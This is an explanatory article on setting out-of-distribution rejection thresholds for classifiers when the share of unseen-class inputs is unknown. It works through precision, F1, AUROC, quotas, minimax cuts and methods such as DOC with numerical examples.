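# Choosing an out-of-distribution threshold when the share of unseen-class inputs is unknown

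## What is decided when a classifier rejects an input as belonging to a new class?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. Its developers train it on labelled examples, adjusting it until its answers mostly match the labels. In use, it will eventually receive inputs from classes that were not on the list. For example, a program that sorts photographs of food might receive a selfie, or a diagnostic model might receive a scan showing a disease absent from its training data. An ordinary classifier cannot answer "none of these", so it labels the selfie as some kind of food. Researchers call such inputs *out-of-distribution* (OOD), and call detecting them OOD detection.

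The term "out-of-distribution" can cover more than new classes. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) separates semantic shift, where inputs come from classes absent from the training data, from covariate shift, where the classes stay the same but the inputs look different. A sketch of a dog is a covariate shift for a classifier trained on photographs of dogs, and the right answer is still "dog". The classifier should reject an input only under semantic shift, when the input comes from an *unseen class* rather than a *known class*.

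One example is a classifier that sorts scientific papers by research field. *Open Graph Benchmark* (2020) includes a dataset for this task, made of computer science preprints in 40 subject areas, labeled by the papers' authors and the archive's moderators. A model trains on older papers and predicts the subject areas of newer ones. New areas appear over the years, and *Open-World Lifelong Graph Learning* (Hoffmann, Galke and Scherp, 2023) counts 21 of the 40 as newly appearing. *Lifelong Learning of Graph Neural Networks for Open-World Node Classification* (Galke, Franke and colleagues, 2020) introduces two similar datasets in which the class is the conference or journal that published the paper. The smaller one has 12 venues, four of which first appear in 2005, 2006, 2007 and 2012. The larger one has 73, of which 23 are new.

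Galke and colleagues also trained models once, on the earliest quarter of the papers, and did not update them. Accuracy fell over the following years on both of these datasets, but levelled off on a third dataset with a fixed set of classes. Part of that fall was unavoidable, because a model with no output for a venue misclassifies every paper from that venue.

### From a score to a decision

To catch papers from a new field, a detector first gives each paper an *OOD score*, a number that should be higher the less familiar the paper looks. The simplest score comes straight from the classifier. For each known field k the last layer of the network produces a number zₖ, and a function called softmax turns these numbers into positive values that sum to 1:

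pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The classifier predicts the field with the largest pₖ. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed using that largest value, the *maximum softmax probability*, as a detector, since it tends to be lower for unfamiliar inputs. Subtracting it from 1 gives a score that points the right way:

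s(x) = 1 − maxₖ pₖ

Suppose there are three known fields. A paper with outputs 4, 1 and 0 gets probabilities of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, so its score is 0.06. A paper with outputs 1.5, 1 and 0.5 gets 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, so its score is 0.49. The second paper looks less familiar, but it may either come from a new field or lie between two known ones. Many newer scores are more elaborate, but this one remains a standard baseline. *DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026), for example, still compares against it.

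A score of 0.49 does not mean a 49% chance that the paper is new, because softmax divides a total of 1 among the known fields whatever the input is. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the average top probability was 91%, which is a score of only 0.09. Even so, a randomly chosen noise image scored higher than a randomly chosen digit about 90% of the time, so the order of the scores was useful even though their size was misleading.

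The size of OOD scores also varies between collections. In the same study, a classifier trained on 40 subjects of Reuters news stories gave stories from 12 held-out subjects an average top probability of 47%. A classifier trained on six subjects gave stories from two held-out subjects an average of 72%. If the OOD score is one minus the top probability, these averages become 0.53 and 0.28. A threshold of 0.4 would be below the average score for unseen stories in the first collection and above it in the second.

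So a score needs a *threshold*, written τ. The system rejects a paper when its score exceeds τ and otherwise files it under a known field. Even an ideal score would need a threshold. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) describes the ideal score as the ratio of how probable an input is among OOD inputs to how probable it is among known ones. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other score catches more OOD inputs at the same rate of false alarms. Raising τ still means fewer false alarms and more misses, so somebody has to choose where to set it.

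Hoffmann and colleagues reserve the term *open-world classification* for methods that include setting a threshold, while most work on OOD detection concentrates on computing scores. In this narrower sense, detection ranks the inputs, and open-world classification also applies a definite rule to them. Other work uses the terms more loosely. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) defines OOD detection itself as sorting inputs into K known classes plus one extra class for everything new, which already requires a decision. The distinction is still worth keeping because a researcher can improve a ranking considerably without giving a librarian any rule for which papers to set aside.

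The harm from each kind of error depends on what the librarian does with those papers. Someone may read them, or use them as the first examples of a new class when the classifier is next retrained. Setting aside a known-field paper by mistake wastes a reader's time, while a new-field paper that the classifier accepts is filed under the wrong field, and nobody has a reason to look for it.

### Counting the outcomes

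Suppose 1,000 papers arrive and 100 of them come from a field that did not exist when training ended. The *true share* of unseen-class inputs, π, is then 0.10. The people running the system do not know π, because finding it would take labels for those papers, so they can only assume a value, the *assumed share* q. Hoffmann and colleagues, for instance, set q to 0.1 in their main comparison, assuming that a tenth of the next period's papers belong to new classes.

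Now let some threshold produce the following counts, which are invented for illustration.

| | Rejected (score above τ) | Accepted | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unseen field | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Known field | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The usual measures all come from these cells:

- The *false-alarm rate* is the fraction of known-field papers that the system rejects: 45/900, or 5%.
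- *Recall* is the fraction of unseen-field papers that it rejects: 80/100, or 80%.
- *Precision* is the fraction of rejected papers that really are from the unseen field: 80/125, or 64%.
- *Accuracy* is the fraction of all 1,000 decisions that are right: (80 + 855)/1,000, or 93.5%.
- *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80), or about 0.71.

The false-alarm rate and recall each use a single row of the table. Precision mixes the rows, so the true share enters into it:

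precision = π × recall / [π × recall + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate]

With the numbers above, precision is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045), or 64% again. If π changes, precision changes even when recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same.

Accuracy is misleadingly high here. A system that rejected nothing would score 90%, because 900 of the papers belong to known fields. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that constantly guessing the more common class can always inflate accuracy in this way. F1 for the unseen field is a fairer measure, because it would be zero for such a system.

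But F1 has several versions. Computing it for the known fields, with "accepted" as the positive class, gives 0.96. The *macro F1* is the average of the two classes' F1 values, about 0.84. The *micro F1* is computed from the pooled counts of both classes, and in a two-way decision it equals the accuracy, here 0.935. Hoffmann and colleagues report micro F1 in one experiment and macro F1 in another, so the label "F1" alone does not identify which version is meant.

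None of these figures measures whether the classifier assigned the 855 accepted papers to the right known field. Hoffmann and colleagues measure that separately, as accuracy on the known classes.

The most common measure in this literature, *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), cannot be calculated from the table. It is the probability that a random unseen-class input scores higher than a random known-class input. The curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. A more direct way to get the same number is to form all 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one unseen-field and one known-field paper and find the share of pairs in which the unseen-field paper scores higher, counting ties as half. Random scores give 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

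AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on a threshold. Squaring every score between 0 and 1 leaves AUROC unchanged, but it moves a paper scored 0.2 to 0.04, from above a cut-off of 0.1 to below it. *Bounded AUKS* (2026) points out that even when AUROC is 1.0, the range of workable thresholds can be wide or negligible. If all papers from known classes score below 0.10 and all papers from unseen classes score above 0.90, any cut-off between those values separates them. If the gap runs only from 0.50 to 0.51, AUROC is still 1.0, but most guesses at a cut-off will miss the gap.

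Readers of the original papers will need to check which class counts as positive, because conventions differ. In the table above, a positive is a paper from an unseen field, and a false positive is a false alarm. Lang and colleagues observe that researchers usually treat known-class inputs as positive instead, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines its measures that way. Under that convention, a false positive is a miss, meaning an unseen-field paper that the system accepted.

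This matters most for FPR95, the false-positive rate when the true-positive rate is 95%. Hassan and colleagues use it for the share of OOD inputs that the system accepts when it accepts 95% of known inputs. The table uses that threshold, with 855 of 900 known papers accepted, so FPR95 by this definition is 20%. *What Information Matters?* (2026) treats OOD inputs as the positives and defines FPR95 as the share of known inputs that the system rejects when it rejects 95% of OOD inputs. Calculating this for the papers in the table would mean lowering τ until the system rejected 95 of the 100 unseen-class papers, then counting how many of the 900 known papers it also rejected.

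Swapping which class counts as positive and reversing the scores leaves AUROC unchanged, but can change the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). For the Reuters classifier with 40 known subjects, Hendrycks and Gimpel report that the same detector on the same stories has an AUPR of 100% with known subjects as positive and 60% with unseen subjects as positive.

### Three kinds of fixed cut-off

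In practice people fix τ in one of three ways, and each way holds a different quantity constant.

The rule might be to reject every paper that scores above a fixed value, such as 0.1. Hoffmann and colleagues use 0.1 as their naive baseline, after rescaling all scores to run from 0 to 1. With maximum softmax probability, this means rejecting any paper whose most likely field gets a probability below 90%. The rule would accept the example paper that scores 0.06 and reject the one that scores 0.49, but it would also accept an input that scores 0.09, the average for the noise images. It needs no extra data, but the number of papers it rejects depends entirely on how the scores are distributed.

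The user can set the threshold τ at a quantile of known-class scores. To do this, they set aside some labelled papers from known fields, called a *calibration set*, and pick the threshold that would accept a chosen fraction of them. With 2,000 such papers and a target of 95%, they sort the scores from low to high and place τ at the 1,900th. The target false-alarm rate, α, is then 5%. Hassan and colleagues describe 95% as the convention. This rule uses no unseen-class papers and no guess about their share, but it does not control recall.

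Under a **quota**, the user ranks the whole incoming pool and rejects a fixed proportion, say the highest-scoring 10%. Unlike the other two rules, a quota can't be applied to each paper as it arrives, because the decision depends on the rest of the pool. The user must also assume what share of the pool belongs to new classes. In the related field of anomaly detection, which looks for irregular data points, the expected proportion of anomalies is called the *contamination factor*. *Estimating the Contamination Factor's Distribution in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2022) describes matching the threshold to this factor as one common approach, but notes that the factor is unknown in most real cases.

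The 0.1 in the score-scale rule is unrelated to the 10% in the quota, because the 0.1 is a position on a scale that the detector's designer chose and the 10% is a fraction of the papers.

When the assumed share q is exactly right, a quota produces as many false alarms as misses. It rejects 100 of the 1,000 papers, and the pool contains 100 unseen-field papers, so for every known-field paper it rejects, it accepts one unseen-field paper. If it correctly rejects 76, it raises 24 false alarms and misses 24, so precision, recall and F1 all equal 76%. With q at 0.2, it would reject 200 papers from the same pool, and at least half of them would have to come from known fields.

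## Why does a fixed cut-off fail when the share of new-class inputs is misjudged?

A wrong guess about the share affects the three kinds of cut-off differently. With a fixed τ, recall and the false-alarm rate do not depend on the share, but precision and the total loss from errors do. With a quota, all four depend on it.

Suppose, for illustration, that OOD scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that the mean is 0 for known-class inputs and 2 for unseen-class inputs. The AUROC is then about 92%. The two distributions overlap, and *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2022) describes such overlap as typical. Only π, the true share of unseen-class inputs, will vary.

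### Precision at different shares

A cut at 1.645 rejects 5% of known-class inputs. It also rejects 64% of unseen-class inputs, since it lies 0.355 below their mean. For 10,000 inputs, these two rates give:

| True share π | Unseen-class inputs rejected | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 3,194 | 250 | 93% | 0.76 |
| 10% | 639 | 450 | 59% | 0.61 |
| 1% | 64 | 495 | 11% | 0.19 |

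If new-class inputs make up 1% of the data instead of the expected 10%, about nine in ten rejected inputs will be false alarms, even though the detector works as well as before.

The precision formula is easier to read when rewritten in terms of odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = [π / (1 − π)] × [recall / false-alarm rate]

The first factor, the ratio of unseen-class to known-class inputs, is 1 at a share of 50%, 1/9 at 10% and 1/99 at 1%. The second, the ratio of recall to the false-alarm rate, depends on the detector and the cut-off, and is about 12.8 here. For half of the rejections to be correct at a 1% share, recall must be 99 times the false-alarm rate. In the example, this requires a cut-off of about 2.9, at which the detector catches only 18% of the unseen-class inputs.

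Real detectors show the same effect. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, calculates precision when 1% of images are synthetic. A single detector would reach 57%, but an ensemble of several would reach only 13% because its false-alarm rate is 9.4 times as high. The study recommends that practitioners derive thresholds from their own base rate, which is sound advice if they know that rate.

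F1 contains precision, so it changes with the share as well. Fourure, Javaid and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly Detection*, tested this on three datasets. They trained a model on normal data only, then varied the number of anomalies in the test set from none to all available. F1 and average precision (a summary of the precision-recall curve) rose as they added more, although the training data stayed the same. They set the threshold from the true proportion of anomalies, so a wrong guess about the share can't explain the rise. Comparing F1 values from test sets with different shares is therefore of little use for deciding which detector is better.

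### The cut with the lowest cost

Precision is only one thing a user might care about. Another is the total cost of the errors, and the cut that minimises it also depends on π. Let a false alarm cost c_F and a miss cost c_M, and let f₀(s) and f₁(s) be the heights of the known-class and unseen-class curves at score s. Rejecting an input with score s is cheaper on average than accepting it when

π · f₁(s) · c_M > (1 − π) · f₀(s) · c_F

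Dividing both sides gives a condition on the likelihood ratio:

f₁(s) / f₀(s) > [(1 − π) / π] × [c_F / c_M]

For the two normal curves the ratio on the left is exp(2s − 2). Taking logarithms gives the best cut:

τ* = 1 + ½ · ln((1 − π) / π) + ½ · ln(c_F / c_M)

When both kinds of error are equally serious, the last term is zero, and the best cut-off is 1.0 if unseen classes make up 50% of inputs, 2.1 if they make up 10%, and 3.3 if they make up 1%. The rarer unseen classes are, the more unfamiliar an input must look to justify rejecting it.

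The next table gives the percentage of all decisions that are wrong when the user sets a cut for one share and meets another.

| Cut | True share 1% | True share 10% | True share 50% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3.30 (best for 1%) | 0.95% | 9.1% | 45.2% |
| 2.10 (best for 10%) | 2.3% | 7.0% | 27.9% |
| 1.645 (5% false alarms) | 5.3% | 8.1% | 20.6% |
| 1.00 (best for 50%) | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Reject nothing | 1.0% | 10.0% | 50.0% |

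Keeping the cut at 1.0 produces 15.9% errors at every share. That is the lowest attainable error rate at a 50% share, but it is more than twice the attainable 7.0% at a 10% share and about 17 times the attainable rate at 1%. In the opposite case, a user who sets the cut for a 1% share but faces 50% misses 90% of the unseen-class inputs and gets 45% of all decisions wrong.

When only 1% of inputs come from unseen classes, even the best cut-off barely improves on rejecting nothing, and it catches only a tenth of those inputs. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, there is little reason to run this detector at that share. People who run one at such a low share presumably think a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

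If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, each best cut falls by ½ · ln 10, or about 1.15, to −0.15, 0.95 and 2.15 at shares of 50%, 10% and 1%. The formula depends only on the product of the share ratio and the cost ratio, so misjudging either ratio by the same factor moves the cut by the same amount. For example, a cut of 2.10 is best for a 10% share with equal costs and also for a 1% share when a miss costs eleven times as much as a false alarm. Estimating the costs carefully is therefore of limited use if the guess about the share is off by a factor of ten.

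So far the example has ignored the classifier's mistakes among known classes. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derive a rule that includes them. It rejects an input x when

r(x) + (c_M − c_R) · [π / (1 − π)] · g(x) > c_F

Here r(x) is the expected loss from the classifier's prediction if x belongs to a known class, g(x) is the likelihood ratio, and c_R is the loss from a correct rejection. If the classifier makes no errors among known classes and c_R is zero, this condition reduces to the earlier one.

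In the fuller rule, the share can change the order in which inputs are rejected as well as the cut-off. Suppose c_M − c_R is 1. One paper lies between two known fields, with r = 0.5 and g = 0.5, and another looks new, with r = 0.05 and g = 5. At a share of 1%, their totals are about 0.51 and 0.10, so the rule rejects the ambiguous paper first. At 50%, the totals are 1.0 and 5.05 and the order reverses, so no single ranking is right for both shares.

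A user needs to know π for some goals but not for others. Franc and colleagues also consider a user who sets limits on the two error rates and then minimises classification errors among the accepted known-class inputs. The optimal rule for that problem does not depend on π. It does depend on π if the user instead requires a minimum precision, defined as the fraction of accepted inputs that belong to known classes. A fixed false-alarm rate, the usual target for cut-offs derived from known classes, is therefore sensible when π is unknown, but it does not guarantee any level of precision.

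### What goes wrong with a quota

With a quota, the damage from a wrong guess has a simple limit that holds for every detector. In a pool of n inputs, πn come from unseen classes and the quota rejects qn. The number of correct rejections cannot exceed either figure. Dividing by the number of rejections, and then by the number of unseen-class inputs, gives:

- precision ≤ π / q when q is larger than π
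- recall ≤ q / π when q is smaller than π

Take a quota of 10%. If the true share is 2%, precision is at most 20%, because at least four in five rejections must be known-class inputs. If the true share is 25%, recall is at most 40%. A perfect detector would reach these limits. The one in the example falls somewhat short of them:

| True share | Cut produced by a 10% quota | Precision | Recall | Best cut for equal costs |
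|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 1.36 | 15% | 74% | 2.95 |
| 10% | 1.72 | 61% | 61% | 2.10 |
| 25% | 2.33 | 93% | 37% | 1.55 |

A fixed τ does not adjust when unseen-class inputs become more common, but a fixed quota of rejections moves the cut in the wrong direction. The cost-minimising cut falls as these inputs become more common. However, they also fill more of the top of the ranking, so the quota is used up at a higher score and the cut rises.

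Each of these cuts would be optimal if a miss were a certain number of times as bad as a false alarm. At a 2% share, the quota suits someone for whom a miss is about 24 times as bad. At 25%, it suits someone for whom a miss is only a fifth as bad. Few users would change their view of the two errors that much because the share changed. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) shows the general connection by turning a limit on the fraction of inputs a system may reject into a problem with a penalty for each kind of error. Those penalties depend on both the limit and the proportion of known-class inputs.

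A quota is still reasonable when it reflects real capacity. If a librarian can read only 100 papers a week, it makes sense to read the 100 with the highest scores, whatever π is. The problem arises when q is an estimate of how many new papers there are.

### A value on the score scale

If the user sets τ to a fixed score, such as 0.1, recall and the false-alarm rate again do not depend on π. But the user does not know either rate, and a threshold of 0.1 may reject almost all inputs or almost none.

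Suppose the scores in the example run from −4 to 6, and the user rescales them linearly to run from 0 to 1. A cut-off of 0.1 then corresponds to −3 on the original scale, so the system rejects 99.9% of known-class inputs and practically all unseen-class ones. Adding one corrupted file with a score of 96 widens the original range from 10 to 100, and 0.1 now corresponds to an original score of 6. The system then accepts every known-class input and all but about 3 in 100,000 of the unseen-class ones, although neither π nor the order of the other inputs has changed.

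Some detectors produce scores that don't lie between 0 and 1. Hoffmann and colleagues note that this is true of one of theirs, which measures the distance from an input to the nearest learned class prototype. They argue that an expected share is easier to choose than a raw threshold, since someone who knows the field can at least have an opinion about the share.

### A cut that costs the same at every share

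For any fixed τ, the expected cost per input is

cost(π) = (1 − π) · c_F · false-alarm rate + π · c_M · miss rate

where the miss rate is 1 − recall. Neither rate depends on π, so the graph of cost against π is a straight line. It starts at the cost of false alarms alone, when π is 0, and ends at the cost of misses alone, when π is 1. With equal costs of 1, the cut of 2.10 has a line that runs from 0.018 to 0.539, and the cut of 3.30 has one from 0.0005 to 0.903.

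The lowest attainable loss at each share forms a curve that never rises above these lines. *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs* (2012) describes it as a well-known result that this curve is concave and that the line of a classifier tuned for one share is tangent to it at that share. The line and the curve almost coincide near that share and separate further away, so a small mistake about the share adds little loss, while a large one can add much more.

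A user with no idea of π can choose a cut whose line is flat. This happens when

c_F · false-alarm rate = c_M · miss rate

*Minimax Regret Classifier for Imprecise Class Distributions* (Alaiz-Rodríguez, Guerrero-Curieses and Cid-Sueiro, 2007) explains why this is the *minimax* choice, the one with the smallest worst-case cost. The flat line touches the curve's highest point, so the minimax cut is also the best cut for the least favourable share. With equal costs in the example, that share is 50%, the cut is 1.0, and the cost is 0.159 at every π.

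This protection adds many errors when unseen classes are rare. At a 1% share, the minimax cut gets 15.9% of decisions wrong, while rejecting nothing gets 1% wrong. Rejecting nothing is better at every share below 15.9%. Giving misses more weight does not remove the problem. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, the minimax cut falls to about 0.25 and rejects 40% of known-class inputs. Its average loss per input is then 0.40, four times that of rejecting nothing at a 1% share.

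Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues call the minimax approach somewhat pessimistic, noting that in direct marketing it can amount to assuming there are no potential customers. Their alternative minimises the largest *regret*, which is the gap between a classifier's cost and the lowest attainable cost at the same share. In the example, this leads to the same cut-off, because the regret is largest when π is 0 or 1, where the lowest attainable cost is zero. The two methods differ when correct decisions have unequal costs, or when the user can rule out some shares.

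Ruling out some shares can greatly reduce the worst-case error. In *Box-Constrained Optimization for Minimax Supervised Learning*, Gilet, Barbosa and Fillatre (2021) let the user set lower and upper bounds on each class's proportion, then minimise the worst-case loss within those bounds. They suggest that medical experts, for instance, could reasonably set a maximum for how common a disease is. If the user in the example is sure that π lies between 1% and 10%, the least favourable share is 10%, so the minimax cut is 2.10. The worst-case error rate then falls from 15.9% to 7.0%.

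Minimising regret over the same range gives a cut-off of about 2.47. Its error rate is 1.35% when the share is 1% and 7.4% when the share is 10%, and it stays within about half a percentage point of the best possible rate throughout the range. So a user who knows the share only to within a factor of ten can still do well with a fixed cut-off, at least when both kinds of error count equally and with these two curves. The large losses occur when the user has no upper bound on the share or relies on a wrong one.

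### When the error rates themselves change

Everything above assumes that the scores within each group keep the same distribution when the share changes. Liu and colleagues need a similar condition for their method, which aims for a chosen recall. Their results hold even if the share differs between setup and use, as long as the unseen-class inputs come from the same distribution.

That condition can fail when the mix of known classes changes. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that known classes have different false-alarm rates under a single threshold, so the overall rate depends on their mix. If one research field has a rate of 2% and another 8%, equal numbers of papers give an overall rate of 5%. If the second field grows to 90% of the known papers, the overall rate rises to 7.4%, even if no papers come from new fields.

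Recall on unseen-class inputs depends on which new classes turn up. If the scores of these inputs in the example averaged 1 instead of 2, the cut-off at 1.645 would catch 26% of them instead of 64%. Benchmarks can hide this dependence. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) notes that they often set the threshold separately for each OOD dataset, while a deployed system needs one threshold for all the inputs it receives.

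In *OpenCoS*, Park, Yun and colleagues (2021) varied the share of unseen-class images while applying the same threshold rule, and the experiment seems at first to suggest that the share hardly matters. Their system learns from a few labelled images and a large unlabelled collection, and tries to detect the images in that collection that belong to other classes. The known classes were six kinds of animal, with four labelled images each, and the unseen classes were the four kinds of vehicle in the same dataset. Each image was scored by its similarity to the nearest known class. The threshold was two standard deviations below the average similarity of the labelled images, which was meant to accept about 95% of known-class images. To vary the share, Park and colleagues kept 20,000 unseen-class images in the collection and reduced the number of known-class images.

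| Share of unseen-class images | 40% | 50% | 67% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Recall | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| False-alarm rate | 36.4% | 27.8% | 18.9% |
| Precision (calculated from the rows above) | 65% | 78% | 91% |

Recall hardly changed, as the derivation predicts, because it does not depend on π. The false-alarm rate nearly halved, which a change of share alone cannot cause when the scores and the cut-off are fixed. Here both varied, because Park and colleagues trained the part of the network that produces the scores on the labelled and unlabelled images together. Each mixture therefore produced different scores, and the rule then gave a different cut-off.

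Precision rose from 65% to 91%. Most of that rise would have happened even if the scores had not changed, since the error rates from the first column would give about 85% precision at a share of 67%. The share can therefore have a large effect on what fraction of the rejected images belong to new classes, even when recall stays constant.

Two features of this test also made a fixed rule look safe. The first is that the share of unseen-class images varied over a narrow range. Going from 40% to 67% triples the odds that an image comes from an unseen class, while going from 1% to 50% multiplies them by 99. In the two-normal example, tripling the odds moves the best cut-off by only 0.55.

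The second is that the detector separated the groups very well, with an AUROC between 98% and 99%. If the means of two normal curves are d standard deviations apart, the best cut for equal costs is

τ* = d/2 + (1/d) · ln((1 − π) / π)

A larger d makes the best cut less sensitive to the share π and makes errors rarer wherever the cut is placed. With d = 6, a cut halfway between the means gets 0.13% of decisions wrong at every share. The lowest possible error rate at a 1% share is 0.02%, so a user who ignores π gets about one more decision in a thousand wrong.

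A badly placed cut-off can still cause many errors when the scores separate known and unseen classes well. Park and colleagues' system ranked images almost perfectly but rejected more than a third of known-class images at the 40% share of unseen-class images. If that share were 1% and both error rates stayed the same, fewer than 3% of the rejected images would come from unseen classes.

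## Can a threshold be set from the known classes alone?

Setting the threshold at a quantile of known-class scores controls the false-alarm rate but not recall. There are several methods for improving on this without examples of unseen classes, but each works only if a particular assumption about unseen-class inputs holds.

### A cut-off from the spread of each class's outputs

Softmax probabilities for the known classes must sum to 1, so a document that fits none of them can still get a high probability for one. *DOC* (Shu, Xu and Liu, 2017) instead gives each known class a separate output. A sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), turns the network's score z for a class into a value between 0 and 1. Training pushes this value towards 1 for documents from that class and towards 0 for those from every other known class. An unfamiliar document can then get a low value for every class, and DOC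 rejects it if each value is below that class's threshold.

The obvious threshold is 0.5. Shu and colleagues raise it for classes whose training documents nearly all have outputs close to 1. They treat those outputs as the lower half of a normal curve centred on 1, and create the upper half by mirroring each output p to 2 − p. The standard deviation of all these points is

σ = √(average of (1 − p)²)

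and the threshold for the class is

t = max(0.5, 1 − 3σ)

Suppose a class has five training documents, with outputs of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.90. The squared shortfalls from 1 average 0.00278, so σ is about 0.053 and t is 0.84. A new document with an output of 0.70 for this class and almost 0 for the others would pass a threshold of 0.5, but DOC rejects it. On an OOD scale of 1 − p, the cut-off for this class falls from 0.5 to 0.16.

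If the outputs followed half a normal curve, only about 0.3% of the class's documents would fall below 1 − 3σ. But real outputs often include a few very low ones, which raise σ substantially. Adding a sixth document with an output of 0.40 raises σ to 0.25. Then 1 − 3σ is also 0.25, so the threshold returns to its minimum of 0.5.

This calculation doesn't involve unseen classes. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.84 helps DOC reject their documents only if those documents tend to get outputs between the two values. If an unseen class closely resembles a known one, its documents may get outputs above 0.84, and DOC will accept them.

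Shu and colleagues tested the rule on newsgroup posts in 20 classes and Amazon reviews of 50 kinds of product. They trained on a random 25%, 50% or 75% of the classes and tested on all the classes. Each class had about 1,000 documents, so unseen classes made up roughly 75%, 50% and 25% of the test documents. The table gives the macro F1 over the known classes and one combined class for rejected documents.

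| Approximate share of unseen-class documents | 75% | 50% | 25% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Newsgroups, threshold 0.5 | 75.9 | 84.0 | 87.4 |
| Newsgroups, DOC's threshold | 82.3 | 85.2 | 86.2 |
| Reviews, threshold 0.5 | 51.1 | 63.6 | 66.2 |
| Reviews, DOC's threshold | 61.2 | 64.8 | 66.6 |

The stricter threshold helps a lot at a 75% share but hardly at all at 25%, where it does slightly worse on the newsgroups. One would expect this from a cut-off that does not adjust to π, but the number of known classes also changes, so the share may not explain the whole difference. The experiment does not cover shares between zero and 25%, where many real uses would fall.

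### When some classes are much larger than others

The classes in those two collections were equal in size, while research fields and publication venues are not. Galke, Vagliano and colleagues (2021), in *Lifelong Learning on Evolving Graphs Under the Constraints of Imbalanced Classes*, adapted DOC to graph data, such as papers linked by citations. If only 100 of 10,000 training papers come from a venue, an output that is always near 0 will be right 99% of the time for that venue, but DOC will then reject most of its papers. Their method, gDOC, multiplies the training loss for each class's output by

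(n − n₊) / n₊

where n is the number of training papers and n₊ is the number in the class. The factor is 99 for a venue with 100 papers and 4 for one with 2,000.

They trained on each year's papers and tested on the next year's, using the collections of 12 and 73 venues. When the larger collection's training data went back only one year, weighting the loss raised macro F1 from 0.01 to 0.13. Most of that gain came from known venues, because macro F1 counts all unseen venues as one class among dozens. They measured detection of unseen venues with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect decisions and 0 for random ones. The best values in their main comparison were 0.10 on the smaller collection and 0.09 on the larger.

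Galke and colleagues also varied the multiplier on σ (3 in DOC) and the minimum threshold (0.5 in DOC). With a minimum of 0.5 or higher, no multiplier improved detection. They explain that the outputs varied so much that the minimum almost always applied. Only multipliers below 1 changed the thresholds, and those made detection worse.

With a multiplier of 3, the minimum of 0.5 applies once σ exceeds 1/6, which happens if as few as 3% of a class's training papers have outputs near 0. With a multiplier of 1, σ has to reach 0.5, which happens only if the outputs are far from forming the tight cluster near 1 that DOC relies on.

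A fixed threshold of 0.75 with no adjustment for σ gave the best detection. That value came from comparing results on test years in which the new venues were already labelled, so it is partly an oracle threshold. A user with data from only the known classes would have had no reason to prefer 0.75 to 0.5.

### Known classes as stand-ins for unseen ones

Another approach is to pretend that a known class is new. Ejilemele and Mendez-Mendez (2023), in *Continual Improvement of Threshold-Based Novelty Detection*, did this with an image classifier that measures how similar an input is to each known class. Its original rule rejects an image if its similarity to every class is more than one standard deviation below that class's average. They replaced "one" with a multiplier η and chose it in three steps:

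1. Leave out one known class and train a model on the rest.
2. Find the η that best accepts the remaining classes and rejects the one left out.
3. Repeat this for every known class and average the results.

They measured "best" either by the average of known-class accuracy and recall or by the geometric mean of the two, called the *G-mean*. They tested the method on digits, clothing and photographs of animals and vehicles, with ten classes in each collection and a random five of them known. For comparison, they also found an oracle threshold by searching with the new class's images in view. These are the results when the first new class arrives, averaged over ten runs:

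| Images | Rule | η | Known-class accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Digits | Original | 1.00 | 84.9% | 96.8% |
| | Leave one class out | 1.56 | 92.8% | 90.8% |
| | Oracle | 1.55 | 92.0% | 93.6% |
| Clothing | Original | 1.00 | 79.5% | 66.8% |
| | Leave one class out | 0.72 | 72.4% | 72.2% |
| | Oracle | 0.82 | 73.7% | 77.4% |
| Animals and vehicles | Original | 1.00 | 55.0% | 54.9% |
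| | Leave one class out | 0.17 | 30.2% | 86.1% |
| | Oracle | 0.62 | 47.2% | 62.2% |

The method comes very close to the oracle on digits and fairly close on clothing. On the photographs it produces a much stricter rule, and known-class accuracy falls from 55% to 30%, although the average of the two accuracies still rises by about three points. But if only 5% of incoming images came from new classes, the system would handle 33% of all images correctly instead of 55%.

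The gains over the original rule are larger in later rounds. By then the system has received labelled images of the earlier new classes and averaged their best thresholds into its own, so the results from those rounds no longer show how well a threshold can be set from the known classes alone.

Leaving classes out works if the next new class differs from the known classes about as much as the known classes differ from one another. That assumption seems reasonable for a tenth digit but less so for a selfie sent to a food classifier. Leaving out each known class in turn also takes one training run per class, or 40 runs for the preprint collection with 40 subject areas.

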